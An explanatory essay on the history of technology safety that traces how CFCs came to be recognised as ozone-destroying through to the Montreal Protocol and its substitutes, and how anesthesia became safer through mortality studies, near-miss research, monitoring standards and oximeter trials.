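Researchers later found one danger that the early tests had missed. In high concentrations, CFC-12 makes the heart abnormally sensitive to adrenaline, the same effect that Levy discovered with chloroform in 1911. When dogs breathed 8% CFC-12 and received an injection of adrenaline, half of them had a marked reaction. In Dallas, 16 of 34 people who died suddenly after deliberately inhaling household or industrial products had used fluorocarbons. The early tests were unlikely to reveal this effect because the guinea pigs in the chamber received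 no adrenaline and had nothing to flee. But the effect requires a concentration more than ten times that of the kitchen leak, so it hardly affects the case for using CFC-12 in refrigerators.

General Motors and DuPont formed a company to sell CFCs under the name Freon, and within five years Frigidaire and other manufacturers had sold 8 million refrigerators that used them. During the Second World War the US military used CFC-12 to spray insecticide. After the war manufacturers put CFCs in cans of hairspray, deodorant and paint, and blew them into plastic to make foam. Unlike refrigerators, which were supposed to keep the gas sealed inside, spray cans were designed to release all of it. The old tests could still show whether the gas would poison the person holding the can. By 1974 factories were making 473,000 tons of CFC-12 a year, and most of it was going into the air.

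### Lovelock's voyage

James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, had invented a detector sensitive enough to find CFCs in air at a few parts per trillion. He wanted to know whether the summer haze over rural England came from industry. Since CFCs had no natural source, they could mark industrial air, but first he had to measure their concentration far out at sea. According to *The Discovery of Global Warming*, the government rejected his funding proposal, and he got a place on a research ship only semi-officially.

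On the voyage to Antarctica and back in 1971 and 1972, Lovelock found CFC-11, a close relative of CFC-12, everywhere he looked, at an average of about 50 parts per trillion. In 1971 he also spoke with Ray McCarthy, who ran DuPont's CFC laboratory. Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved* calls this one of two chance conversations that changed the course of atmospheric research. Lovelock's estimate of the amount of CFC-11 in the air was close to the total ever manufactured, so apparently almost nothing was removing it.

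When Lovelock published the measurements in 1973, he wrote that the presence of these compounds "constitutes no conceivable hazard". According to *The Discovery of Global Warming*, he did not want to stir up environmentalists. His claim was very well supported as far as poisoning was concerned, since the guinea pigs had survived CFC-12 at four billion times the average concentration he measured for CFC-11. But he had not looked for any other kind of harm, and he took the gas's persistence, itself a warning sign, as further evidence that it was inert.

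### Molina and Rowland's mechanism

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about Lovelock's measurements early in 1972, in a discussion about whether CFCs could help meteorologists track the movement of air. Rowland wondered what eventually happened to the CFCs, and in 1973 he and Mario Molina, who had just joined his research group, began to work through the possibilities.

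Most gases leave the lower atmosphere when sunlight breaks them up, rain washes them out, or they react with other substances in the air. CFCs do not absorb the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere, they barely dissolve in water, and they react with almost nothing, so they leave only by rising into the stratosphere, which begins about 10 to 15 kilometers above the ground. Winds mix the air so thoroughly that even heavy molecules reach that height.

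The stratosphere contains most of the world's ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Above much of that ozone, CFCs meet ultraviolet light strong enough to break off a chlorine atom:

CCl₂F₂ + ultraviolet light → CClF₂ + Cl

The chlorine atom then takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and gives it to a free oxygen atom:

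Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Adding the last two reactions gives O₃ + O → 2 O₂, and the chlorine atom can react again. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before some other reaction removes it from the cycle, which explained how a trace gas could matter. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had already worked out the chlorine cycle while studying exhaust from the planned space shuttle, but Molina and Rowland identified a source of chlorine that was already enormous.

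Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, published in June 1974, estimated that CFCs last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere and would build up to 10 to 30 times their current level. The arithmetic resembles filling a leaky bath. If *B* is the amount in the air, *E* the amount released each year and τ the average lifetime in years, then

yearly change in *B* = *E* − *B*/τ

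The amount of CFCs in the air, *B*, stops growing when yearly losses equal yearly releases, *E*. This happens at *B* = *E*τ, where τ is the average lifetime of CFCs in the air. With a lifetime of 40 years and a final level 10 times that of 1974, the air in 1974 held only about four years' worth of releases. About nine-tenths of the buildup was still to come, even if production never increased.

That December, Molina and Rowland called for a ban on CFCs in aerosol sprays. The same month, McCarthy told Congress that DuPont would stop making CFCs if credible scientific evidence showed they threatened health.

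### Predictions that kept changing

Atmospheric scientists were unusually well prepared to examine the theory. They had been arguing since 1970 about whether a fleet of supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer, and the US Department of Transportation had paid for a large research program. They already had computer models of stratospheric chemistry and could add chlorine to them. The US National Academy of Sciences used such models to estimate how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC releases continued at about the same rate.

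| Year of report | Predicted eventual loss |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7%, with a range of 2–20% |
| 1979 | About 16% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The estimates changed because chemists were still measuring how fast dozens of reactions ran. In 1976 they realized that chlorine could combine with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate, which does not destroy ozone, and the predicted loss fell. In 1977 laboratory measurements showed that a reaction involving nitric oxide was much faster than chemists had thought, and the prediction rose. Revised rates for other reactions then lowered it again.

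The United States acted on the first of these estimates, before anyone had detected any loss of ozone. Shoppers were already buying fewer CFC sprays, and manufacturers were selling alternatives. Federal agencies announced plans for a ban in 1976, and it took effect in 1978. Alexander Schmidt, head of the Food and Drug Administration, called it "a simple case of negligible benefit measured against possible catastrophic risk". Morris quotes this in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, along with a remark by Russell Peterson, a White House adviser and former DuPont chemist: "Chemicals are not innocent until proven guilty."

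Schmidt's argument worked well for hairspray, because a pump or another propellant could dispense it. The usual replacement propellants were propane and butane, which burn, so the ban brought back some of the fire hazard that CFCs had removed. It was much harder to call refrigeration a negligible benefit, and the ban did not cover refrigerators, air conditioners, foams or solvents. Canada and some Nordic countries also restricted sprays. The European Community settled for limits on production capacity and a partial cut in aerosol use.

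A British scientific review, quoted in the court transcript *Day 011* (McSpotlight, 1994), found that releases of many CFCs fell from 1974 to 1982 and then began to rise again. Demand for CFCs in other uses was growing, but governments felt little pressure to do more because the predicted ozone loss was shrinking. DuPont had cut back its search for substitutes around 1980.

In 1984, all the estimates of the harm came from models that contained only reactions between gases. The best estimate had fallen by more than half since 1976, and measurements still showed no clear global loss, so someone could reasonably have argued that the aerosol ban had been hasty. The wide range in the 1976 report allowed for errors in the rates of the gas reactions, which is uncertainty in the strict sense, but it could not allow for a kind of reaction that nobody had included in the models.

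### The hole over Antarctica

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley station since 1957. Its instrument compared two wavelengths of sunlight, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that it absorbs weakly. The results are in Dobson units, 100 of which correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimeter thick at ground level. The October average had been around 300 for years, but by 1984 it had fallen to about 200.

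Joseph Farman, who ran the program, at first suspected that the old instrument was faulty. The survey sent a new one, which gave the same result, and records from a British station farther north showed a smaller drop. Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin published the finding in May 1985. About a third of the ozone was disappearing each spring, while the latest models predicted a loss of 2–4% many decades later.

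Shigeru Chubachi, a Japanese scientist, had told a conference in 1984 that spring ozone was low at another Antarctic station. He had less than a year of measurements, and hardly anyone noticed. Other scientists took Farman's result seriously because he had 27 years of measurements. The European Environment Agency called the discovery "essentially serendipitous", because nobody had set up the Halley program to look for damage from CFCs. The program's budget had been hard to defend for the same reason.

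A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978. Its software flagged any reading below 180 Dobson units, because nobody had ever recorded one that low, but it kept the data. The popular story that it threw away the low readings because they seemed impossible is wrong. In 1984 NASA scientists noticed a large cluster of flags over Antarctica from the previous October. They checked the readings against a ground instrument at the South Pole, which showed about 300 units, a value later found to be wrong. The scientists were still working on the problem, and had submitted a summary to a conference, when Farman's paper appeared.

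The flag delayed the discovery because the readings went unexamined for months, and a faulty reference then made correct measurements look wrong. But because NASA had kept the flagged data, its scientists could go back and map the hole year by year. The hole covered an area larger than Antarctica.

### The missing chemistry

The 1974 mechanism could not explain the hole. It needs free oxygen atoms, which are plentiful at about 40 kilometers, where the models predicted the greatest loss. The ozone over Halley was disappearing at about 20 kilometers, where free oxygen atoms are scarce. Most of the chlorine there should also have been bound in two compounds harmless to ozone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate.

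Scientists proposed three explanations for the ozone hole. Some thought that a recent peak in solar activity had created nitrogen compounds that destroyed ozone. Others suggested that ozone-poor air was rising from below. In 1986 Susan Solomon, Rolando Garcia, Rowland and Donald Wuebbles proposed that chlorine was destroying the ozone after all, and that clouds made this possible.

The Antarctic stratosphere is so cold in winter, below about −78°C, that thin clouds form out of nitric acid and water. On the surface of the cloud particles, the two harmless compounds react with each other:

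HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas builds up through the dark winter. The nitric acid stays in the particles, so there is less nitrogen in the air to lock the chlorine up again. When the sun returns in spring, it splits the chlorine gas into atoms, which attack ozone. Molina and Luisa Molina then found a cycle that needs no free oxygen atoms:

2 Cl + 2 O₃ → 2 ClO + 2 O₂

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

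Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂

Together these reactions turn two ozone molecules into three oxygen molecules and release the chlorine. Two ClO molecules must meet for the cycle to proceed, so its speed rises with the square of the ClO concentration. Doubling the chlorine makes the cycle run about four times as fast, which helps explain why ozone loss grew so suddenly around 1980.

The three explanations made different predictions, so researchers could test them. In the spring of 1986 Solomon led a team to McMurdo Station in Antarctica. The team found too little nitrogen dioxide for the solar explanation, and unusual amounts of a chlorine compound that normal chemistry would not produce. It concluded that chlorine chemistry "probably plays an important role". In August and September 1987 a NASA aircraft flew from Chile into the hole. By September 16, its instruments showed ozone falling sharply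 wherever chlorine monoxide (ClO) rose sharply.

Molina and Rowland were right that CFCs carried chlorine to the stratosphere, where it destroyed ozone. Later measurements also confirmed the damage they predicted at 40 kilometers. But their theory was a poor guide to polar winters with high chlorine, an untested condition in which the worst of the harm occurred. The theory was enough to show that people should stop releasing CFCs, but it badly underestimated the urgency.

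### A treaty that countries could revise

On the same day, September 16, about two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol to restrict CFCs. The cause of the hole was still officially unsettled, and the negotiators had deliberately based their discussions on the global models. The protocol required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs and halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries had an extra ten years.

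Halving CFC releases was not nearly enough. By the bath formula, the final amount in the air is proportional to the amount released each year, so the cut would only halve the final level. Molina and Rowland had expected that level to be 10 to 30 times the 1974 level, and half of that is still 5 to 15 times.

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol expected to get the limits wrong, so they wrote a procedure for changing them. From 1990, the member countries had to review the controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and its cost. They could then tighten the schedule for any chemical already on the list. If they could not agree unanimously, a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of consumption of the listed chemicals could decide, and its decision would bind every member without new ratification.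 Adding a chemical was harder because it required a formal amendment.

The members used this procedure almost at once. In March 1988 a large scientific review found that ozone had also declined over the Northern Hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The evidence had taken more than thirteen years to meet the condition in McCarthy's promise to Congress. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and two years later they moved the date to 1996. They also set up a fund to pay for the change in developing countries and restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

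The revisions depended on the availability of substitutes as well as on science. Each time the expert panels reported that an industry could manage without CFCs sooner than expected, stricter dates became easier to accept. Producers also had something to gain, because a treaty that forced everyone to switch would create a large new market for the companies with the best substitutes.

### The world without the treaty

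In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues used a computer model to estimate what would have happened if production of CFCs and related chemicals had grown by 3% a year. The world would have lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and two-thirds by 2065. By then, someone in Washington, D.C. would have sunburned in about five minutes at midday in summer. Paul Young and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the world would also have warmed by an extra 2.5°C by the end of the century. About a third of that warming would have occurred because plants damaged by ultraviolet light would have absorbed less carbon dioxide.

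These models show what the chemicals would have done, which is different from what people would have done. Nobody would have watched two-thirds of the ozone layer disappear over 80 years while steadily increasing production. A fairer comparison would be with a world that acted ten or twenty years later. The delay would still have been expensive, because chlorine leaves so slowly. If releases stop completely, the amount of CFC-12 falls according to

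*B* = *B*₀ × e^(−*t*/τ)

where *B*₀ is the amount at the start and *t* the number of years since. With a lifetime of about 100 years, half of it is still there after 69 years.

That is also why recovery is slow, even though the treaty has ended more than 98% of production and use of the chemicals it covers. In its 2022 report, the scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. The hole's size varies greatly with the weather. It was large and long-lasting from 2020 to 2023, partly because of smoke from Australian wildfires and a volcanic eruption near Tonga. American government scientists ranked the 2025 hole as the fifth smallest since 1992.

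Ozone varies so much from year to year that a few good years are weak evidence of recovery. In 2025 Solomon, Peidong Wang and colleagues compared observations, by month and altitude, with the pattern that models predict as chlorine declines. They found the pattern and were 95% confident that the fall in ozone-depleting chemicals had caused it. The theory let them recognize a recovery that was not yet clear in the total amount of ozone.

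Continued monitoring also revealed violations of the rules. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that CFC-11 in the air was declining more slowly than expected, which meant that someone was releasing about 13,000 extra tons a year. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the extra CFC-11 to eastern China, where investigators found factories using it to make foam. The Chinese government took action against the factories, and by 2019 the extra releases had largely stopped.

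### The problems with the substitutes

The first substitutes were HCFCs, which resemble CFCs but contain hydrogen. The hydrogen makes them break down more easily in the lower atmosphere, so less chlorine reaches the stratosphere. HCFC-22, the most common, does about a twentieth as much damage to ozone per kilogram as CFC-11. Governments accepted HCFCs as a temporary measure, and the treaty now requires countries to phase them out too.

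Some of the replacements were also more toxic than the CFCs they replaced. In 1997 doctors in Belgium described nine industrial workers who developed liver disease after an air-conditioning system leaked a mixture of two HCFCs. CFCs damaged the ozone layer, but they had the low toxicity Midgley had designed them for, and people had come to assume that refrigerants of this type were safe to breathe.

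The next group, HFCs, contain no chlorine and do not significantly harm ozone, but they trap heat. A kilogram of HFC-134a, which replaced CFC-12 in car air conditioners, warms the planet about 1,400 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide over a century. The climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan had warned in 1975 that CFCs also trap heat, and CFC-12 is several times worse than HFC-134a, so the switch helped the climate at first. But demand for air conditioning was growing quickly. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce HFCs by 80–85% over the following decades, although the treaty was written to protect the ozone layer.

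Manufacturers then turned to HFOs, which break down in days or weeks and so trap very little heat. One of them, now common in new cars, turns almost entirely into trifluoroacetic acid, or TFA. Rain carries the acid to the ground, and no known natural process destroys it at a meaningful rate. Its concentration in rain and groundwater is rising but remains far below the levels that have harmed laboratory animals. Some scientists consider the danger minimal. Others argue that low levels don't justify adding more of a chemical that nobody can remove. In 2025 the European Chemicals Agency consulted on a German proposal to classify TFA as toxic to reproduction.

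Many new household refrigerators avoid all of these chemicals by using isobutane, which breaks down quickly and has almost no effect on climate or ozone. Kettering's specification would have ruled it out because it is flammable. Engineers limit the fire risk by using very little. If a refrigerator leaked 150 grams into the 30-cubic-meter kitchen and the gas mixed evenly, the air would contain about 0.2% isobutane, roughly a ninth of the lowest concentration that can burn. The gas could still ignite close to the leak before it mixed, so manufacturers also keep switches and other sources of sparks away from it.

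## Anesthesia since the 1950s: safer practice without a settled mechanism

The safety tests on CFCs missed the risk to the ozone layer because nobody knew such harm was possible. Anesthetists in the 1950s, by contrast, knew most of the ways an anesthetized patient could die, even though they could not explain how their drugs made people unconscious. Over the next half-century, anesthesia became one of the safer parts of medicine while scientists continued to argue about how it works.

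### Beecher and Todd count the deaths

Two Harvard doctors, Henry Beecher and Donald Todd, believed that anesthesia was killing more people than necessary. Their *Study of the deaths associated with anesthesia and surgery* (1954) reviewed 7,977 deaths among 599,548 patients at ten university hospitals between 1948 and 1952. Unlike the Victorian chloroform doctors, they had a count of everyone who had received an anesthetic. One patient in 75 died of some cause, and one in 1,560, or about 384 people, died from the anesthesia. They estimated that anesthesia caused 2.4 times as many deaths as polio in 1952.

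Beecher and Todd unexpectedly found about six times as many anesthetic deaths with muscle relaxants as without them. These drugs paralyze the muscles so that a surgeon can work more easily. They descend from curare, a South American arrow poison that a Montreal doctor had introduced into general anesthesia only in 1942.

To check whether doctors gave relaxants to sicker patients, Beecher and Todd graded the physical condition of 13,204 patients from 1952. *Residual Neuromuscular Blockade (NMB), Reversal, and Perioperative Outcomes* (Hammermeister, Bronsert and colleagues, 2016) reports that the grades were similar whether or not patients had received a relaxant. But equally healthy patients can have very different operations, and a surgeon is more likely to want slack muscles for a long operation on the abdomen than for a short one on a finger. A surgeon and an anesthesiologist at each hospital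 also decided which deaths to blame on anesthesia, without precise published criteria. If they already distrusted the new drugs, they may have blamed the drugs too readily.

Cullen (1964), in *Halothane*, recalled a "tremendous emotional reaction" to the study. Some anesthetists, and rather more surgeons, banned relaxants.

A better remedy was to breathe for the patient, because the way curare kills was already known. According to Hale's *Curare*, the French physiologist Claude Bernard showed in the nineteenth century that the drug acts where nerve meets muscle and that its victims die from lack of oxygen. A paralyzed patient can therefore survive as long as ventilation continues. The danger is that the doctor stops it too early, which later research suggests is easy to do.

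Doctors can now check for leftover paralysis by sending four electrical pulses to a nerve and comparing the muscle's fourth twitch with its first. In a trial of more than 500 patients given a single dose of a relaxant and no antidote, 45% reached the recovery room with a fourth twitch less than 90% as strong as the first. Yet most of the 2,636 anesthesiologists surveyed in 2008 thought that fewer than 1% of patients had significant weakness after surgery. A weak twitch does not always mean trouble for the patient, but the gap is so wide that many doctors were probably missing cases. These findings do not prove what killed the patients of 1948–1952, but they make a ban look like the wrong response to a real warning.

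### Cooper's near misses

A study of deaths needs many patients, and the drugs and machines may change before it is finished. Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer who joined Massachusetts General Hospital in 1972, instead studied things that had nearly gone wrong. He told Massachusetts General Hospital (2022) that the idea came from a NATO-sponsored conference in 1973, where somebody suggested the *critical incident technique*, a way of collecting accounts of significant events from the people who were there. Investigators had already used it in aviation.

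Cooper's team interviewed 47 anesthesiologists and trainees at one hospital and asked them to describe mishaps, whether or not the patient was harmed. One person recalled two mishaps and another recalled 27. The team extracted 359 preventable incidents from these accounts, sorted the details under 23 headings, and used a computer to look for patterns. The incidents ranged in severity from a faulty laryngoscope, the instrument for looking down a patient's throat, to a death after a breathing tube came apart.

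*Preventable anesthesia mishaps* (1978) reported that human error accounted for 82% of the incidents and equipment failure for only 14%. The most frequent incidents were disconnected breathing circuits, followed by accidental changes in gas flow and syringe mix-ups. Incidents often involved haste, distraction, poor communication or unfamiliar equipment.

Cooper's team found that poor equipment design contributed to many kinds of human error, so the figure of 82% does not mean that anesthetists simply needed to be more careful. If a hose can slip off silently, an alarm is likely to help more than telling anesthetists to be vigilant. In 1986 the American Society of Anesthesiologists made it a basic standard to use a device that continuously detects disconnections, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), which Cooper helped to establish. However, most alarms that sensed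 pressure failed to detect several common interruptions in the gas supply.

Better alarms could not deal with every kind of mistake. APSF's *Accident Analysis Points Way to Greater Safety* points out that in at least a third of Cooper's incidents, the anesthetist was paying attention but made some other mental error. Even lessons about people did not always apply at other hospitals. At the second hospital Cooper's team studied, handing a patient over to a relief anesthetist caused as many incidents as it caught, a striking difference from the first.

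Near misses are far more common than deaths, but interviews cannot show how often they happen because nobody knows what fraction people remember or admit. In *Critical Incidents, Anesthesia Safety And Record Keeping*, Cooper (2000) said that perhaps the main thing his team had learned was how much it did not know. He wanted machines to record each operation automatically, like a flight recorder.

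The method also cannot show that accepted practice is itself dangerous, even with better records. Because it was studying preventable mistakes, Cooper's team sensibly counted an incident only if the anesthetist had clearly departed from accepted practice or equipment had malfunctioned, and it left out doubtful cases. If someone had interviewed 47 practitioners who used chloroform in 1890, they would have described many lapses of attention but probably never mentioned light anesthesia as a cause of death.

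### The Harvard standards

Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues (1987), in *Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School*, explain that the standards began when Harvard's own malpractice insurer asked whether major anesthesia accidents were preventable. A committee drew up minimum monitoring rules for all nine Harvard teaching hospitals, covering basics such as blood pressure. The department adopted the rules in March 1985, revised them that July and published them in 1986.

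The Arizona Society of Anesthesiologists had endorsed similar advice a month before Harvard did. Its guidelines, reproduced in APSF's *Is There Minimal Essential Monitoring*, recommended an oxygen analyzer with an alarm, a low-pressure alarm on the ventilator, and two of three methods of monitoring the heart and circulation. Unlike Arizona's guidelines, the Harvard rules were mandatory. *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) reports that the committee expected resistance but met none.

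National standards followed quickly. In 1982 an American television documentary warned that 6,000 people would die or suffer brain damage from anesthesia. Ellison Pierce, who became president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists soon afterward, was especially worried about doctors mistakenly putting breathing tubes into the esophagus. This sends oxygen to the stomach, and the patient can die before anyone notices. Pierce started a standards committee, and its secretary, John Eichhorn of Harvard, brought the university's unpublished rules as a model, according to APSF's *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*. The society adopted its own version in October 1986. In *ASA Adopts Basic Monitoring Standards*, Eichhorn quoted the committee's hope for "a major impact in reducing unexpected deaths".

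Eichhorn later looked for that impact in the insurer's files. Among more than a million anesthetics at the nine hospitals between 1976 and 1988, he found 11 major accidents caused solely by anesthesia. In eight of them, which he judged preventable, the patient was not breathing properly or not getting enough oxygen. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, an American government review, reports that only one of the accidents happened after Harvard adopted the standards.

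This sounds impressive, but the numbers are very small. Only about a quarter of the period came after the standards. Suppose that they made no difference, that the hospitals were equally busy throughout, and that each of the 11 accidents therefore had a one in four chance of falling in the later years. The probability that at most one of them did so is

0.75¹¹ + 11 × 0.25 × 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

A record this good would therefore occur by chance about one time in five. Training, drugs and equipment were also changing during the same years, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects from those of the standards.

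### A trial with 20,802 patients

A randomized trial can separate them, and Danish researchers led by Moller ran one on the pulse oximeter, which shines light through the skin, usually of a finger, to measure how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Many different mishaps often lower blood oxygen, so the oximeter can warn of trouble whatever the cause. The researchers randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have an oximeter or not, during the operation and in the recovery room, and published the results in 1993. Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues (2014) reviewed this trial and four smaller ones in *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring*.

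| | Oximeter | No oximeter |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,312 | 10,490 |
| Staff diagnosed low oxygen | 7.9% | 0.4% |
| Signs that the heart muscle was short of blood | 12 patients | 26 patients |
| One or more complications after surgery | 10% | 9.4% |
| Died in the hospital | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Death possibly due to anesthesia | 3 patients | 4 patients |

Staff diagnosed low oxygen far more often in the oximeter group because the oximeters let them detect it. In a smaller trial that allowed a fairer comparison, the same researchers put oximeters on every patient but hid the readings for half of them. In the recovery room, low oxygen was 1.5 to 3 times less common among the patients whose readings staff could see. Doctors acted on those readings by giving more oxygen and more of a drug that reverses the effect of opioids on breathing. But their patients had just as many complications and went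 home no sooner.

One possible reason is that a moderate dip in oxygen does little harm, so correcting it makes little difference. Pedersen and colleagues favor this explanation. Another is that the Danish anesthetists were skilled enough to notice and treat problems in patients who had no oximeter. Most complications of surgery may also have nothing to do with oxygen levels during the operation.

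The trial was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in complications from 9.5% to 8%, so it is good evidence against a big improvement in complications overall. But it was too small to show whether oximeters prevent deaths from anesthesia. Only four patients in the group without oximeters died in a way that anesthesia might explain. If oximeters had prevented every such death, the result would have been four deaths against zero. When four deaths are split at random between two equal groups, all four fall in the group without oximeters one time in 16, so even that result would not have been statistically significant by the usual standards.

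The number of patients needed follows from a standard formula. Let *p* be the death rate without the precaution, and suppose that the precaution halves it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p* + *p*/2) ÷ (*p*/2)² ≈ 47/*p*

Four deaths in 10,490 patients give a rate, *p*, of about 1 in 2,600. At that rate, the trial would have needed nearly 250,000 patients, twelve times as many as it had. If the true rate were 1 in 200,000, the trial would have needed 19 million.

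Pedersen and colleagues found no evidence that oximeters affect the outcome of anesthesia, but this does not show that they have no effect. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* notes that none of the randomized trials was big enough to detect an effect on deaths. There are also a few hints of benefit. Signs that the heart was short of blood were half as common with oximeters, although this was one of many comparisons and the staff who recorded the signs knew which patients had the device. In an American trial with 1,219 patients recovering from heart or chest surgery, 8 monitored patients went back to intensive care with lung problems, compared with 27 of the others. However, the groups did not clearly differ in total returns to intensive care, and each had 14 deaths.

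Anesthesiologists in the Danish trial were more enthusiastic about oximeters than its results alone justified. Eighteen percent said that an oximeter had helped them avoid a serious event, and 80% felt more secure with one. They could not know what would have happened to those patients without it. But they had reason for confidence apart from the trial, since everyone agreed that a patient without oxygen soon suffers brain damage or dies. Many anesthesiologists in rich countries now refuse to work without an oximeter, so a trial large enough to settle whether oximeters improve outcomes will probably never happen.

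### How far did death rates fall?

The most quoted estimate is a twentyfold fall in the risk of death. In a 2017 lecture summarized in APSF's *Pioneer in Patient Safety and Simulation Speaks at the International Forum*, Cooper cited studies that put the risk for healthy patients at about 1 in 10,000 thirty or forty years earlier and 1 in 200,000 more recently. *Pediatric Anesthesia Specialty Societies and Multi-Institutional Collaborations* gives a much smaller fall, from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 13,000 over 50 years.

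Much of the disagreement probably comes from which patients and deaths each estimate counts. Healthy patients having planned operations die less often than surgical patients in general. Estimates are also higher when they include every death to which anesthesia contributed, rather than only those it caused alone. Beecher and Todd's 1 in 1,560 and the figure of 1 in 200,000 describe different patients, so the more than hundredfold difference between them is not a reliable measure of improvement.

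Cooper said in 2000 that the figure of 1 in 200,000 was "probably not accurate" and that he didn't think anyone knew the real one. Later estimates are also imprecise because deaths are so rare. *A Retrospective Study on Canine and Feline Mortality during Anaesthesia*, a veterinary paper that uses human patients for comparison, cites a study of 785,467 people in which 0.0005%, or about four, died from anesthesia alone. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 77,000 to 1 in 720,000.

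Pooling many studies reduces random error but does not resolve problems of definition. *Mortality and cardiac arrest rates of emergency surgery* (2024) combines 35 studies from 41 countries, with more than three million anesthetics. Deaths around the time of the operation fell from 227 per 10,000 before 2000 to 46 per 10,000 since. These are deaths from any cause, including the injury or illness that required surgery. Deaths within 30 days fell only from 346 to 292 per 10,000, a difference that chance could explain. The two measures come largely from different studies, so some of the apparent fivefold fall in deaths around the time of the operation may reflect which hospitals reported results.

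Hardly anyone doubts that anesthesia is safer than it was in 1954, but it is hard to tell which changes made it safer because so many happened together. *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* lists better devices, Cooper's research, the cost of malpractice insurance, the television documentary, the new foundation and the national standards. If the risk for healthy patients was already 1 in 10,000 around 1980, a good part of the improvement may have come before any of these.

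### How anesthetics work

Around 1900 Meyer and Overton independently noticed that the better an anesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it a patient needs. For inhaled drugs the rule is roughly

concentration needed × solubility in oil ≈ constant

An anesthetic gas ten times as soluble in oil as another works at about a tenth of the concentration. The rule holds over several orders of magnitude, for drugs with very different structures.

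The rule suggests that anesthetics bind weakly to something oily, but it doesn't show what that is. Nerve cells have membranes made of fatty molecules called lipids, so the obvious inference was that anesthetics work by dissolving in the membranes. *General Anesthetics*, a 2025 review, describes a later version of this idea, in which bulky anesthetic molecules accumulate in the membrane and make it swell. In other versions, the drugs change its thickness or elasticity. But many proteins also have greasy pockets where an oil-soluble molecule can lodge.

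Most researchers now look for the mechanism in proteins, especially the channels that let charged particles in and out of nerve cells. The best-known candidate is the GABA-A receptor, which makes a nerve cell less likely to fire when the chemical messenger GABA binds to it. According to *Ageing and anaesthetic sensitivity*, a review published in October 2026, the injected drugs propofol and etomidate and the inhaled anesthetics all produce unconsciousness by strengthening this receptor's response.

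Other recent reviews reach less certain conclusions. Kale, Goldstein and Pandit (2026), in *Are "GABAergic" Agents Really So Selective for GABA*, reviewed 310 laboratory studies and found that very few of the drugs act far more strongly on their supposed target than on others. Most affect many targets, which makes labels such as "GABAergic" hard to justify. These experiments were done outside the living body, so they cannot show which targets matter in a patient. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* (2025) also concludes that it is unclear which targets are most relevant.

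A minority of researchers still hope to find a single mechanism. *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (2025) argues that such a regular rule points to one shared target, and proposes that the target is microtubules, the tiny tubes that help give cells their shape. The regularity needs explaining, but many proteins with similar greasy pockets could also produce it.

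### Two kinds of ignorance

How anesthetics make patients unconscious is still an open question, but by the 1950s doctors could mostly explain how they kill. Doctors knew that a patient dies within minutes if oxygen stops reaching the blood or the heart stops pumping it. This was an explanatory theory, from which they could predict that a new relaxant, a loose hose and a tube in the esophagus would all kill in the same way. Engineers could use it to decide what to measure, so they could build a disconnection alarm without a theory of consciousness. People who cite anesthesia as proof that a technology can become safe before anyone understands it, as they sometimes do in arguments about AI, are confusing how anesthetics work with how they kill.

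Levy's discovery was useful for the same reason. Vandam (1988) notes in *Controversies in Anesthesia* that Levy's experiment with adrenaline still mattered to anesthesiologists in the 1980s, long after most had given up chloroform, because related drugs can cause the same heart failure.

Doctors were slower to recognize harm when they did not know how a drug caused it. Halothane, a nonflammable gas introduced in the 1950s, seemed safe in its first trials on patients. After several years of wide use, doctors began to report liver failure in patients after operations, which an oximeter or a disconnection alarm would not have warned them about. A national study in 1966 found a possible link, and Vandam writes that clinicians took a long time to accept it. Chloroform was already known to damage the liver, but the people who introduced halothane had overlooked this.

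How anesthetics act on nerve cells is still not settled, and the answer may matter for preventing some of the harms that worry anesthesiologists today. In a 1998 study, tests found a decline in mental function in 25.8% of elderly patients a week after surgery and in 9.9% after three months. Low oxygen, the best-understood danger of anesthesia, was not a significant risk factor and does not seem to be the cause. Researchers also disagree about whether anesthetics damage the developing brains of young children, with some experiments showing harm and others protection.

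## General rules drawn from the cases, 1980–2013, and how well they hold

Anesthetists learned much of what they know about safety from their own accidents. When a hazard is slower to appear or more widespread, waiting for accidents can be ruinous. From about 1980, several writers compared technologies to find rules that would help with the next one. They disagreed most about whether people should restrict a technology before they understand it, or use it and correct their mistakes.

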